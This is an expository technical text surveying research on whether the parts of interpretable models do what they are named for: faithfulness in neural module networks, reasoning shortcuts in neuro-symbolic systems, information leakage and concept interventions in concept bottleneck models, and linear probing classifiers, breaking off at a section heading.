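A neural module network assembles itself from small trained parts to suit each question. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, it runs a program:

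- *find* looks for dogs and gives every candidate box in the picture a probability of containing one;
- *filter* takes those probabilities and keeps the boxes with black dogs;
- *count* turns each set of probabilities into a number, and a last step compares the two numbers.

The appeal is that a person can follow the reasoning and, if the answer is wrong, should be able to use the boxes to find the step that failed. This only works if each module performs the operation it is named for.

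Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested this on two datasets in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. In NLVR2, the network decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. In DROP, it answers questions about a passage of text, often by comparing or adding numbers. Annotators marked what each module should have selected, using boxes for 536 NLVR2 examples and stretches of text for 215 DROP questions. The researchers call a module faithful if its output matches these annotations. They supplied the correct program in each test so that a badly chosen program could not cause the errors.

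On photographs, the modules choose from boxes that a separate object detector proposes. A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5, and the box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with an annotated one. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated boxes that the module found. F1 combines the two in a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if both are high. The best possible F1 was 0.89 because the detector sometimes misses an object.

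On text, each module spreads a probability of 1 over the words of the passage. The faithfulness loss is

$$I=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,s_i}p_j\Big),$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the annotated stretches and $p_j$ is the probability on word $j$. Lower is better, but zero is often out of reach. A module with four correct stretches can do no better than put a quarter of its probability on each, which gives a loss of about 5.5 with natural logarithms. The loss is therefore useful for comparing networks on the same questions and less useful as an absolute grade.

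The results on photographs were as follows.

| Version of *count* | Further changes | Answer accuracy | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flexible network | none | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| plain sum | none | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| small graph-based counter | none | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| small graph-based counter | each module sees only its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| small graph-based counter | *find* and *filter* pretrained with labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
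| small graph-based counter | both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate network had by far the least faithful modules. A network with no modules reached 71.7% accuracy, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the modular design made the reasoning readable with almost no loss of accuracy. The best remedies together lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and raised faithfulness to roughly half of the ceiling.

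Part of the remaining gap arises because some objects are hard to recognise. In the most faithful network, *find* scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, but 0.05 for safety pins. A module that misses a safety pin still has its intended function but performs it badly. Recognition difficulty can't explain the differences between the rows of the table, because all the networks had to recognise the same objects.

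### How one module takes over another's work

The flexible counter shows how the problem arises. It receives the probabilities from the earlier modules, along with visual features that describe what each box contains. It adds up the features, weighted by the probabilities, and passes the total through a small neural network. Because the features contain enough information to tell a dog from a chair, the counter can learn to recognise dogs itself. Once it does, *find* can output almost any probabilities that let the features through, and the final loss does little to correct it. In one example, *find* gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and the counter still produced the correct answer, three.

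The plain sum makes this impossible. It only adds the probabilities, with no parameters or visual features, so it can output three only if the probabilities add up to three. The training signal from a wrong count therefore goes directly to *find* and *filter*. However, the sum counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts twenty boxes with a 5% chance each as one dog. The graph-based counter avoids both mistakes by learning to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones. It has fewer than 300 parameters and also doesn't use the visual features.

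*Find* can also do the work meant for *filter*. Language models give each word a representation that depends on the rest of the sentence, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may already contain "red". *Find* can then select only the red cars, leaving *filter* with nothing to do. In an example from Subramanian and colleagues, the sentence was about llamas eating. *Find* was supposed to select all the llamas but selected none, presumably because none of them was eating. When the researchers blanked out the other words, it found the llamas.

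On text, some of the networks had a module that could read the answer directly from the passage and skip the other steps. In networks trained without correct programs, removing this module improved the faithfulness loss from 9.5 to 6.9, but the F1 score for answers fell from 63.5 to 60.8. (On DROP, F1 measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.)

Supervising modules directly avoided this trade-off. The researchers used simple heuristics to guess which numbers and dates in a passage a question referred to, and added a loss for the two modules that locate them. The faithfulness loss fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score did not drop (65.7, compared with 65.3 before). Modules without labels of their own also became more faithful, with the loss falling from 13.7 to 7.6 for *find* and from 16.9 to 10.7 for *filter*. This suggests that a designer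 may not have to label every stage, since a module with a fixed role restricts what its neighbours can do.

It is less clear whether faithful modules also handle new kinds of questions better. In one test on text, the training questions asked for maximums and "greater than" comparisons, and the test questions asked for minimums and "less than". Module supervision raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3, but the added labels may have helped in ways other than making the modules faithful. On photographs, the researchers tested longer programs, programs with more filters, and combinations of modules that were absent from training. Faithful networks did no better in any of these tests, and the least faithful one tended to do best. These results suggest that correct intermediate values help when a new task reuses them in a new way, as when a module that finds the right numbers feeds a minimum instead of a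 maximum, but may not help when the flexible counter can handle the new questions on its own.

### Fixed rules: digit sums, shapes and driving

A designer can stop a later module from taking over by replacing it with a fixed rule, as in the digit task with the adder. The theory predicts that these systems, called neuro-symbolic, can still learn reasoning shortcuts. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks for measuring how often this happens. Each task comes with the true concepts, which the researchers use for testing.

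The car that confuses pedestrians with red lights comes from one of these tasks, BDD-OIA, a set of about 23,000 dashcam pictures with labels for four actions (forward, stop, left and right) and 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian". A network that mixed up these two concepts would report a red light as its reason for stopping at a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues point out that this also undermines formal safety checks. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the pedestrian concept is on, but the proof would not guarantee that the car stops for pedestrians.

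Because researchers can't rearrange real dashcam pictures at will, Bortolotti and colleagues also built SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes with the same actions and concepts. They used it alongside two simpler tasks. In one, the network learns to add two handwritten digits from pairs that are both even or both odd. In the other, it classifies coloured shapes by whether they fit a pattern. The table shows results for two systems, averaged over ten runs. DeepProbLog reasons with probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. The F1 scores are averages over the possible labels or concept values.

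| Task | System | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Concept collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Digit sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Shapes | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Shapes | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Generated driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Generated driving scenes | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

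The first row shows the clearest reasoning shortcut, since the sums are nearly always right even though the digits are nearly always wrong. The researchers chose these tasks because they have shortcuts, so the results can't be used to estimate how common shortcuts are in general. They do show that networks learn shortcuts under ordinary training when shortcuts exist. The driving figures average over all the concepts, so they don't separately measure the confusion of pedestrians with red lights.

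To test how wrong concepts affect predictions, Bortolotti and colleagues changed the rule in the generated scenes so that the vehicle may cross a red light in an emergency. Label F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks. Confused concepts would produce such a drop, but they may not be the whole cause, because an ordinary network without concept slots fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47.

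The last column measures how far a network merges different concepts. Concept collapse is

$$\mathrm{Cls}=1-\frac{p}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of values a concept can take and $p$ is the number of values that the network ever outputs. A digit reader that only ever outputs four of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.6, which is close to what DeepProbLog did. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give an example of how this can happen. Suppose the training pairs are 0 with 6 and 2 with 8. A reader that takes both 0 and 6 for a 3, and both 2 and 8 for a 5, gets the sums 6 and 10 right with two values instead of four.

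Collapse can be zero even when a network learns the wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, which has zero collapse because it still uses all its values. In practice, the fuzzy-logic system on the shapes task had a collapse of 0.00 but a concept F1 of only 0.35. A collapse of zero also does not guarantee that a new decoder could recover the concepts. The formula measures only whether each value ever occurs, so a slot filled with random digits would also score zero.

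All these measures need concept labels for testing, which many designers don't have. Marconato and colleagues suggest instead training several networks until their outputs are accurate, then comparing their concepts. If a task allows many shortcuts, different networks will probably learn different ones, and the disagreement between their concepts reveals the problem. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are correct, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

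### How many labels a repair takes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies on the digit-sum task, including the reconstruction loss and an entropy term that rewards the digit reader for using many different values. The others use some digit labels. The table gives the concept F1 for DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss, which penalises concept predictions that conflict with the rule and the label.

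| Remedy | Digit labels | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Reconstruction | none | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Entropy term | none | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Partial labels | every 4 and every 9 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Entropy term and partial labels | every 4 and every 9 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| All three together | every 4 and every 9 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
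| Pretraining the digit reader | one picture per digit, plus altered copies | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Prototypes | one picture per digit | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction can in theory rule out merged digits, but the collapse stayed at 0.70 in all three systems. Labelling two digits completely also did little by itself, because the network could still shuffle or merge the other eight. The entropy term discourages merging and the partial labels fix part of the code, so they complement each other, but even together they failed with the semantic loss.

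Prototypes did well in all three systems with only ten labelled pictures. The encoder turns each picture $x$ into a vector $z$, and the vector of the labelled picture for digit $c$ serves as its prototype, $m_c$. (With several labelled pictures, the prototype is their average.) The probability that a new picture shows $c$ depends on how close the two vectors are:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert z-m_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-\lVert z-m_{c'}\rVert^2)}.$$

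The same ten pictures were much less useful for pretraining an ordinary digit reader, even with more than 150 altered copies. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's explanation is that the reader then trains on thousands of pairs for which only the sum matters, and this training can move it towards a shortcut. With prototypes, every update for an unlabelled picture depends on its distance from the labelled ones. On the shapes task, however, pretraining worked nearly as well, and DeepProbLog scored 0.91 with it compared with 0.94 with prototypes. The shapes vary so little that a few examples were enough for an ordinary reader. Prototypes also need a labelled example of nearly every concept. When two of the shape and colour concepts were unlabelled, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.42.

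Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, kept the prototypes and simplified the rest. Their method, Soft-PNet, lists concept combinations that fit the label, such as 1 and 9 or 2 and 8 for a sum of 10. It gives more weight to the combinations that better match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average. The designer therefore doesn't have to write a new differentiable loss for each rule.

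With one labelled picture per digit, Soft-PNet classified 96.4% of digits correctly on the digit-sum task, compared with 27.3% for an earlier method that searches through valid combinations without prototypes. On small Sudoku boards, where the network only has to judge whether a filled board is valid, the earlier method classified 75.8% of boards correctly but only 31.8% of digits. Soft-PNet classified 89.8% of boards and 98.6% of digits correctly. For the 2025 method, which combines prototypes with the semantic loss, Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported a concept F1 of 0.98 with hardly any variation. Galván-López and colleagues measured 0.83 on pairs that mix even and odd digits, and the large spread between seeds suggests that some runs still learned shortcuts.

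The remedies work poorly on driving data. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 of the real dashcam pictures (2,646 labels). Prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.08 to 0.16 and reduced collapse from 0.82 to 0.35. They describe this as a significant improvement, but a concept F1 of 0.16 is far too low for anyone to rely on the concepts, and the standard deviation of 0.15 is almost as large as the score. Pretraining on the same pictures gave a concept F1 of 0.05. The concepts that an ordinary DeepProbLog system learned from the labelled pictures also got worse as the researchers added end-to-end data, meaning pictures with only action labels. Galván-López and colleagues leave the driving data to future work.

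The likely reason for the difference is that pictures of a 7 resemble each other as a whole, whereas two streets with a red light may have little else in common. A single labelled street scene doesn't indicate which part is the red light. More labels help to some extent. On the generated scenes, Bortolotti and colleagues gave a network with a trained linear head about 700 examples labelled for the most safety-critical concepts, and it reached a concept F1 of 0.61, the highest of the five systems they tested. Its label F1, about 0.60, was the lowest, and they attribute this to a head too simple for the traffic rules. Large pretrained models could supply such labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong, and the network would then learn their mistakes.

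## Experiments on concept bottlenecks: extra information in named units

The digit and driving systems had few or no concept labels, and their slots often held the wrong values. Labelling every concept largely solves that problem, but a unit that predicts its concept almost perfectly can still carry other information that the head uses. This is called leakage, and unlike a reasoning shortcut, it can occur when the concept is right.

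### Three ways to train with concept labels

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary image networks into concept bottleneck models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that compares each unit with the label for its concept. The head receives only these units. In one task, the network grades the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other, it identifies 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as the colour of the wings.

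There are three ways to train such a model:

- In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept labels and the head learns from the true concepts. The head receives the encoder's predictions only at test time.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's predictions.
- In joint training, both learn at once from a weighted sum of the two losses.

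Joint training uses the intermediate-supervision loss $L(\hat y, y)+\lambda\,\ell(z, c)$, where $\ell$ sums the errors over all concepts. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, and as $\lambda$ grows, training approaches sequential training. At any value in between, the final loss $L$ also changes the concept units.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified | Bird attributes wrong |
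|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End-to-end, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not worsen predictions. On the birds, joint training lowered species error by over four points compared with sequential training, while attribute error hardly changed. The units may have become slightly better at predicting their concepts, or they may have begun to carry other information that helps identify the species. Attribute error can't show which happened, because it depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls.

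### How a score carries more than its concept

Suppose the unit for "black wings" gives a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. Scores of 0.62 and 0.71 then both mean that the bird has black wings. But if crows tend to score 0.62 and ravens 0.71, a head with a threshold of 0.66 can separate them. The concept loss pushes both scores towards 1 without removing the difference. A head can also distinguish 0.98 from 0.99, and scoring 0.98 instead of 0.99 adds only about 0.01 to the concept loss.

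Joint training rewards such differences whenever they help with the final output. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) studied models of the same x-rays and birds using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a given score. Sinha and Zhang (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that the maps covered irrelevant areas, such as the background, as well as the places where the concept was visible. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that joint training was the cause and proposed training the encoder without the final task.

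The maps are indirect evidence because they show what a score depends on, not what information the head extracts from it. The bird data also allow another explanation. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy attribute labels by majority vote, which gave all birds of a species the same labels. An encoder that recognises the species from any part of the picture can therefore predict the wing colour correctly without using the wings.

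Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that separate training does not prevent leakage. They trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so the correct answer to both was always no. They then froze the encoder and trained a head to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept labels were the same for every digit, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

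The encoder had never been trained to distinguish odd digits from even ones. Its scores were informative because they depend on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and different digits lie at different distances. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the pictures vary, and a classifier using only that direction can tell odd from even 86% of the time.

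A second experiment measured how much extra information joint training can put into the units. The data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the label was positive if at least two of them were true. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the network units and labels for only two. They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the two known concepts agree, they decide the label, and if they disagree, the missing one does. Any head that sees only the two true values can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999. Each of its two units also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, even though the three concepts are independent in the data.

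Giving the network a spare unit for the missing concept did not reliably help. The spare unit learned that concept in only some runs, and it sometimes also carried information about the two labelled concepts.

### Measuring leakage

The 0.875 in that experiment is a ceiling, and any performance above it must come from leakage. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the same idea as a general measure:

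$$\Lambda=\max\big(\text{accuracy of the model}-\text{best accuracy from the true concepts},\;0\big).$$

The test used small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, described by eight broad concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops", for example, so the true concepts can't separate them. The best possible accuracy from the true concepts alone is 60%. An ordinary jointly trained bottleneck scored 91.2%, so $\Lambda$ was about 31 points.

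This measure doesn't require access to the units, but it only works if the ceiling is low. On the bird data, the true attributes identify every species, so the ceiling is 100% and $\Lambda$ is zero no matter how much the scores leak.

Measures based on information look at the units directly. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of excess. A unit $z_j$ has task leakage if $I(z_j;y)>I(c_j;y)$, meaning that it says more about the label than its concept does. It has inter-concept leakage if $I(z_j;c_i)>I(c_j;c_i)$, meaning that it says more about another concept than its own concept does. Such quantities are hard to calculate for real networks, so researchers estimate them. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose a property $n$ that is not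 among the concepts and train two classifiers to predict it, one from the true concepts and one from the concepts and the units together. Their score is the share of the uncertainty about $n$ that the units remove:

$$\frac{H(n\mid c)-H(n\mid c,z)}{H(n)},$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty, estimated by each classifier's cross-entropy.

On computer-generated scenes of simple objects, where the task was to name the object's shape, the units of an ordinary bottleneck removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls and 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle. The figures for a network without concept labels were 45.5% and 42.7%. Concept labels therefore reduced the extra information without eliminating it. But a high score only establishes that a new decoder could recover the property, not that the head that names shapes uses it, and naming a shape does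 not require the viewing angle.

In a third test, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a picture of a frog may get the labels of a truck, and then retrains the whole model. The labels now carry no information about the picture or its class, so a model that relies on concepts should do no better than chance, which is 1% on a dataset with 100 classes. A model with strictly yes-or-no concepts reached 1.0% accuracy. A label-free model, which takes its concepts from a language model and scores them with a pretrained image-and-text network, reached 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels.

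The cause is simple algebra. In many label-free models the concept scores are weighted sums of the image features, and the class scores are weighted sums of the concept scores. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the two steps collapse into one:

$$W_g\,(W_f\,h)=(W_g W_f)\,h=W h,$$

where $h$ is the list of image features. With enough concepts, the head's weights $W_g$ can undo whatever the concept weights $W_f$ did, as a trained head can with any invertible change. Tapli and colleagues used random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts, and then terms from Roman law, and such models still classified more than 85% of pictures from 100 classes correctly. They propose adding a non-linear step to the concept encoder. That prevents the collapse, but it can't be a complete cure, since the encoder in the odd-and-even experiment was non-linear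 too.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Users can correct a concept bottleneck, which is one of its attractions. If a radiologist sees that what the model took for a bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone-spur unit and let the head recompute the grade. Replacing a predicted concept with its true value is called a concept intervention. In experiments, the true value comes from the labels. With soft scores, Koh and colleagues set the unit to the 95th or 5th percentile of its usual values instead of exactly 1 or 0.

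If the head uses the concepts as intended, correcting them should improve its output. In Park's tests on birds, a model with yes-or-no concepts identified 67.3% of species on its own and 76.8% after five corrections per picture.

Leakage can cause a correct intervention to make the final answer wrong. For example, the model correctly predicts that the crow has black wings, with a score of 0.62, and the head classifies the bird as a crow because the score is below its threshold of 0.66. If a user then confirms the concept by setting the score to 1, the score exceeds the threshold and the head classifies the bird as a raven. The intervention overwrote the extra information that the head used to distinguish crows from ravens.

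On the clothing pictures, the accuracy of the ordinary bottleneck also fell as Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected more concepts, from 91% to about 60%, the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. This is stronger evidence of extra information than the accuracy of a classifier trained on the units, because it shows that the head had been using the information the corrections removed.

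A fall in accuracy can have causes other than leakage. For example, birds with a black crown usually have a black throat. If a user corrects the crown but not a mistaken throat, the head may receive a combination that did not appear in training. This can happen even when the concepts leave nothing out. A rise in accuracy does not rule out leakage either. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector, with one version for "present" and another for "absent", both computed from the picture. An intervention switches between the versions and leaves the extra information in place. Espinosa Zarlenga found that such models respond to corrections about as well as models with very little leakage, or better. Yet in one test by Almudévar and colleagues, the units of concept embedding models carried more unrelated information than those of a network trained without any concept labels.

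### Whether leakage has to be removed

Almudévar and colleagues trace the whole problem to the concept loss. It requires each unit to predict its concept, but it doesn't forbid the unit to carry anything else. In the worst case a unit could encode the entire picture and still satisfy the loss. They conclude that these models never had a real bottleneck and add one with a penalty. The unit $f_j(x)$ for each yes-or-no concept gets a fixed target $t_j$, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The training loss gains the term

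$$\gamma\sum_j\big(f_j(x)-t_j\big)^2,$$

up to a constant factor, and random noise added to the units blurs the small differences that remain. A crow and a raven should then get nearly the same value for black wings.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal, because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack, so that $I(y;x\mid c)>0$, a model without leakage cannot use it. He proposes keeping this extra information but separating it from the part of the representation that an intervention changes. He considers leakage benign if the separate part holds all the information about the label that the concepts leave out (sufficiency), and if the information a concept carries about the label is in the part that the intervention changes (localisation).

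To encourage this, he adds a loss on the final output computed with every predicted concept replaced by its true value. The replacement removes any information hidden in the exact scores, so training favors storing it elsewhere. He tested a model with 22 bird attributes and 500 free units, which have no assigned meaning. It identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with the same attributes, and predicted the attributes about as well.

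He also compared the heads by listing, for each species, the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting values. He takes this as a sign that the two kinds of model use the concepts in a similar way, but the comparison leaves out the combined effect of the many smaller weights. That effect is probably large, since the free units are the main difference between a model that is right about half the time and one that is right almost three quarters of the time. The experiment makes a good case that leaky models can be useful and correctable, but it does not show that their answers can be traced to the 22 attributes.

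Part of the disagreement is about what "leakage" means. Almudévar and colleagues object to extra information in named units. The 500 free units have no names, and a user who knows about them will not mistake them for wing colours. Espinosa Zarlenga counts extra information in either kind of unit as leakage.

The stronger challenge to his proposal came from a paper he co-authored, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). It proves that corrections can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. For example, suppose the label equals a single concept, the encoder sometimes gets that concept wrong, and a free unit is 1 exactly when the encoder is wrong. The head can learn to flip the concept whenever the free unit is 1, which makes every answer right. But if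 a user then corrects a wrong concept, the free unit is still 1, so the head flips the true value and gives a wrong answer.

Training on fully corrected concepts would discourage that arrangement. But few users will check fifty attributes, and the loss does not account for the model's performance after only three or four corrections. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the models did slightly better after full correction than before any correction. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point rose above its level before any correction. Adding a second loss that penalises any single correction that makes the output worse reduced that share to 51.4%.

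These percentages overstate the problem, because an order counts as harmful however small the increase in the task loss. The worst increase along an order averaged 0.0054, and the second loss reduced it to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. But all these figures are averages over many birds, and a small average can include pictures for which a correct intervention changes a right answer to a wrong one.

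### What the remedies cost

Any accuracy beyond the maximum achievable with the true concepts must come from other information. If the concept set is incomplete, a remedy must therefore either lose that extra accuracy or provide another route for the information. Kalampalikis and colleagues compared several designs on the bird pictures and on the clothing pictures, where they used first the incomplete set of eight concepts and then a complete set of eleven.

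| Design | Clothing, 8 concepts | Clothing, 11 concepts | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft bottleneck | 91.2% | 92.0% | 73.8% |
| Hard concepts (stochastic model) | 57.7% | 90.8% | 70.6% |
| Soft concepts with restricted links | 57.1% | 92.3% | 71.1% |
| Restricted links and a side channel | 92.4% | 92.4% | 72.9% |
| No concepts | 92.7% | 92.7% | 74.9% |

Hard concepts pass only a yes or a no to the head, so 0.62 and 0.71 become the same value. This lowered accuracy by about one point with a complete set of clothing concepts and by more than 30 with the incomplete set. Park also found small drops from plain soft models to plain hard ones, of 0.3 points on birds and 1.3 on pictures from 100 classes. Hard concepts need not lower accuracy if the model also learns which concepts occur together. Park's model sorts pictures into types that share a typical combination of concepts, such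 as all-black birds. It identified 72.4% of the birds, compared with 67.5% for the soft model, and its accuracy dropped to chance when Park shuffled the concept labels.

The rounding has to come last. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a method that runs the encoder several times with random units switched off, to measure how uncertain it is about each concept. Averaging the soft scores from these runs still leaked, whereas rounding each score first removed the unearned accuracy on test data with uninformative concepts. Even strictly hard concepts are not leak-proof in large numbers, because twenty yes-or-no units can distinguish about a million cases. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit pictures than one might expect. (Sinha and Zhang's survey reports that they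 found hard concepts to leak more than soft ones, but their main examples of leakage all come from soft ones.)

With restricted links, the designer specifies which concepts may influence which classes, so that "tops" can affect the score for a T-shirt but not for a sandal. This stopped measurable leakage on the clothing pictures without any rounding, but the designer has to know the right links in advance.

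A side channel is a separate path from the picture to the head for information the concepts leave out. It recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. But the concepts then explain only part of each answer, so Tapli and colleagues reject side channels. If the channel is too strong, the head may not use the concepts at all, and correcting them then has no effect. Kalampalikis and colleagues counter this by switching the whole channel off at random during training, which forces the head to use the concepts where it can.

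The explicit penalty of Almudévar and colleagues has a less predictable effect on accuracy. At its strongest setting, it lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% on birds and from 73.8% to 70.5% on a set of everyday pictures. On the everyday pictures, it barely reduced the extra information, as the units still removed 17.6% of the uncertainty about other properties, compared with 18.5% without the penalty. On the generated scenes, a weak penalty cut the information about floor and wall colours from 18.1% to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly. Models with hard concepts named only about 30% of the shapes correctly, so the units must still have carried information about shape, which the colour measure could not detect. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy to 30% as well.

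Adding the missing concepts avoids most of these drawbacks. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large gap between soft and hard accuracy as a sign that the concept set needs improving. The clothing results fit this advice. Adding three concepts for the season in which people wear an item raised the accuracy ceiling from 60% to 100% and brought the hard-concept model within two points of the network without concepts.

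## How a probing classifier works and what its held-out loss measures

A concept bottleneck has a named unit for each concept, so its designers can compare the unit's score with the label directly. Most networks have no such units, so researchers have to train a separate decoder to find out whether a layer contains information about a digit or a pedestrian. The result depends a good deal on how they train and score the decoder.

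Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a small classifier to every layer of an image network. If $h_k$ is the list of numbers at layer $k$, the classifier computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are its own parameters and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is a linear probe, because it forms only weighted sums of the features before it converts them to probabilities. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without changing what they measure. They mostly predicted the same classes as the network's final output, but they pointed out that the method works for any other set of labels too.

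### From a frozen network to a held-out loss

A careful version of the procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that training the probe cannot change the representation.
2. Run the network on labelled examples and store each intermediate representation $z$ with the label $c$ of the property in question.
3. Divide the examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
4. Fit the probe to the training set by lowering its cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln q(c\mid z)$, where $q(c\mid z)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.
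5. Repeat with other settings, such as a larger probe or a stronger weight decay, and keep the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation set.
6. Compute the cross-entropy of that one probe on the test set. This is the held-out loss.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained 50 probes for each estimate and scored only the best one on the test set. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) calculate the number of probes to train by multiplying the numbers of representations, properties, kinds of probe and settings. For example, twelve layers, five properties, two kinds of probe and 50 settings require 6,000 probes.

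The second step requires choosing which representation to probe, which is easy to get wrong. A language model has a separate representation at every layer for every word or word fragment, and probing the wrong one can make information look absent. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) predicted a language model's next move as it reasoned through a grid maze. For one model, accuracy hardly depended on which layer between the 11th and the 20th they used, but choosing promising positions in the text instead of random ones raised accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points at every layer.

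The third step goes wrong if near copies of the same example end up on both sides of the split. Two frames of a driving video taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe can recognise the street and repeat the label. Splitting by source avoids this by keeping all frames from one drive together. Dimofte and colleagues similarly kept each chain of reasoning on one side of the split.

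Accuracy is the more familiar score, but it uses only the probe's top answer and ignores the rest of the probabilities. Suppose 10% of street scenes contain a pedestrian, and a layer lets a probe sort the scenes into two groups: a fifth of them with a 40% chance of a pedestrian, and the rest with a 2.5% chance. "No pedestrian" is still the best answer for every scene, so accuracy is 90% with or without the representation. The cross-entropy, however, falls from 0.325 to 0.228 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

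The loss also penalises overconfidence, so a probe can be more accurate than guessing and still have a higher loss. A poor held-out loss may mean that the probe is badly calibrated, and reporting accuracy alongside it helps to identify such cases.

A low training loss shows very little, because a linear probe on a layer of 1,000 numbers can fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 1,001 examples, unless the examples line up in some special way. Alain and Bengio studied several networks, including Inception v3, which has a few million features in some early layers. They warned that the probe's results would be meaningless if it merely fitted noise, so they used a random subset of the features. They also considered the validation loss more meaningful than the training loss.

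### A lower limit on information

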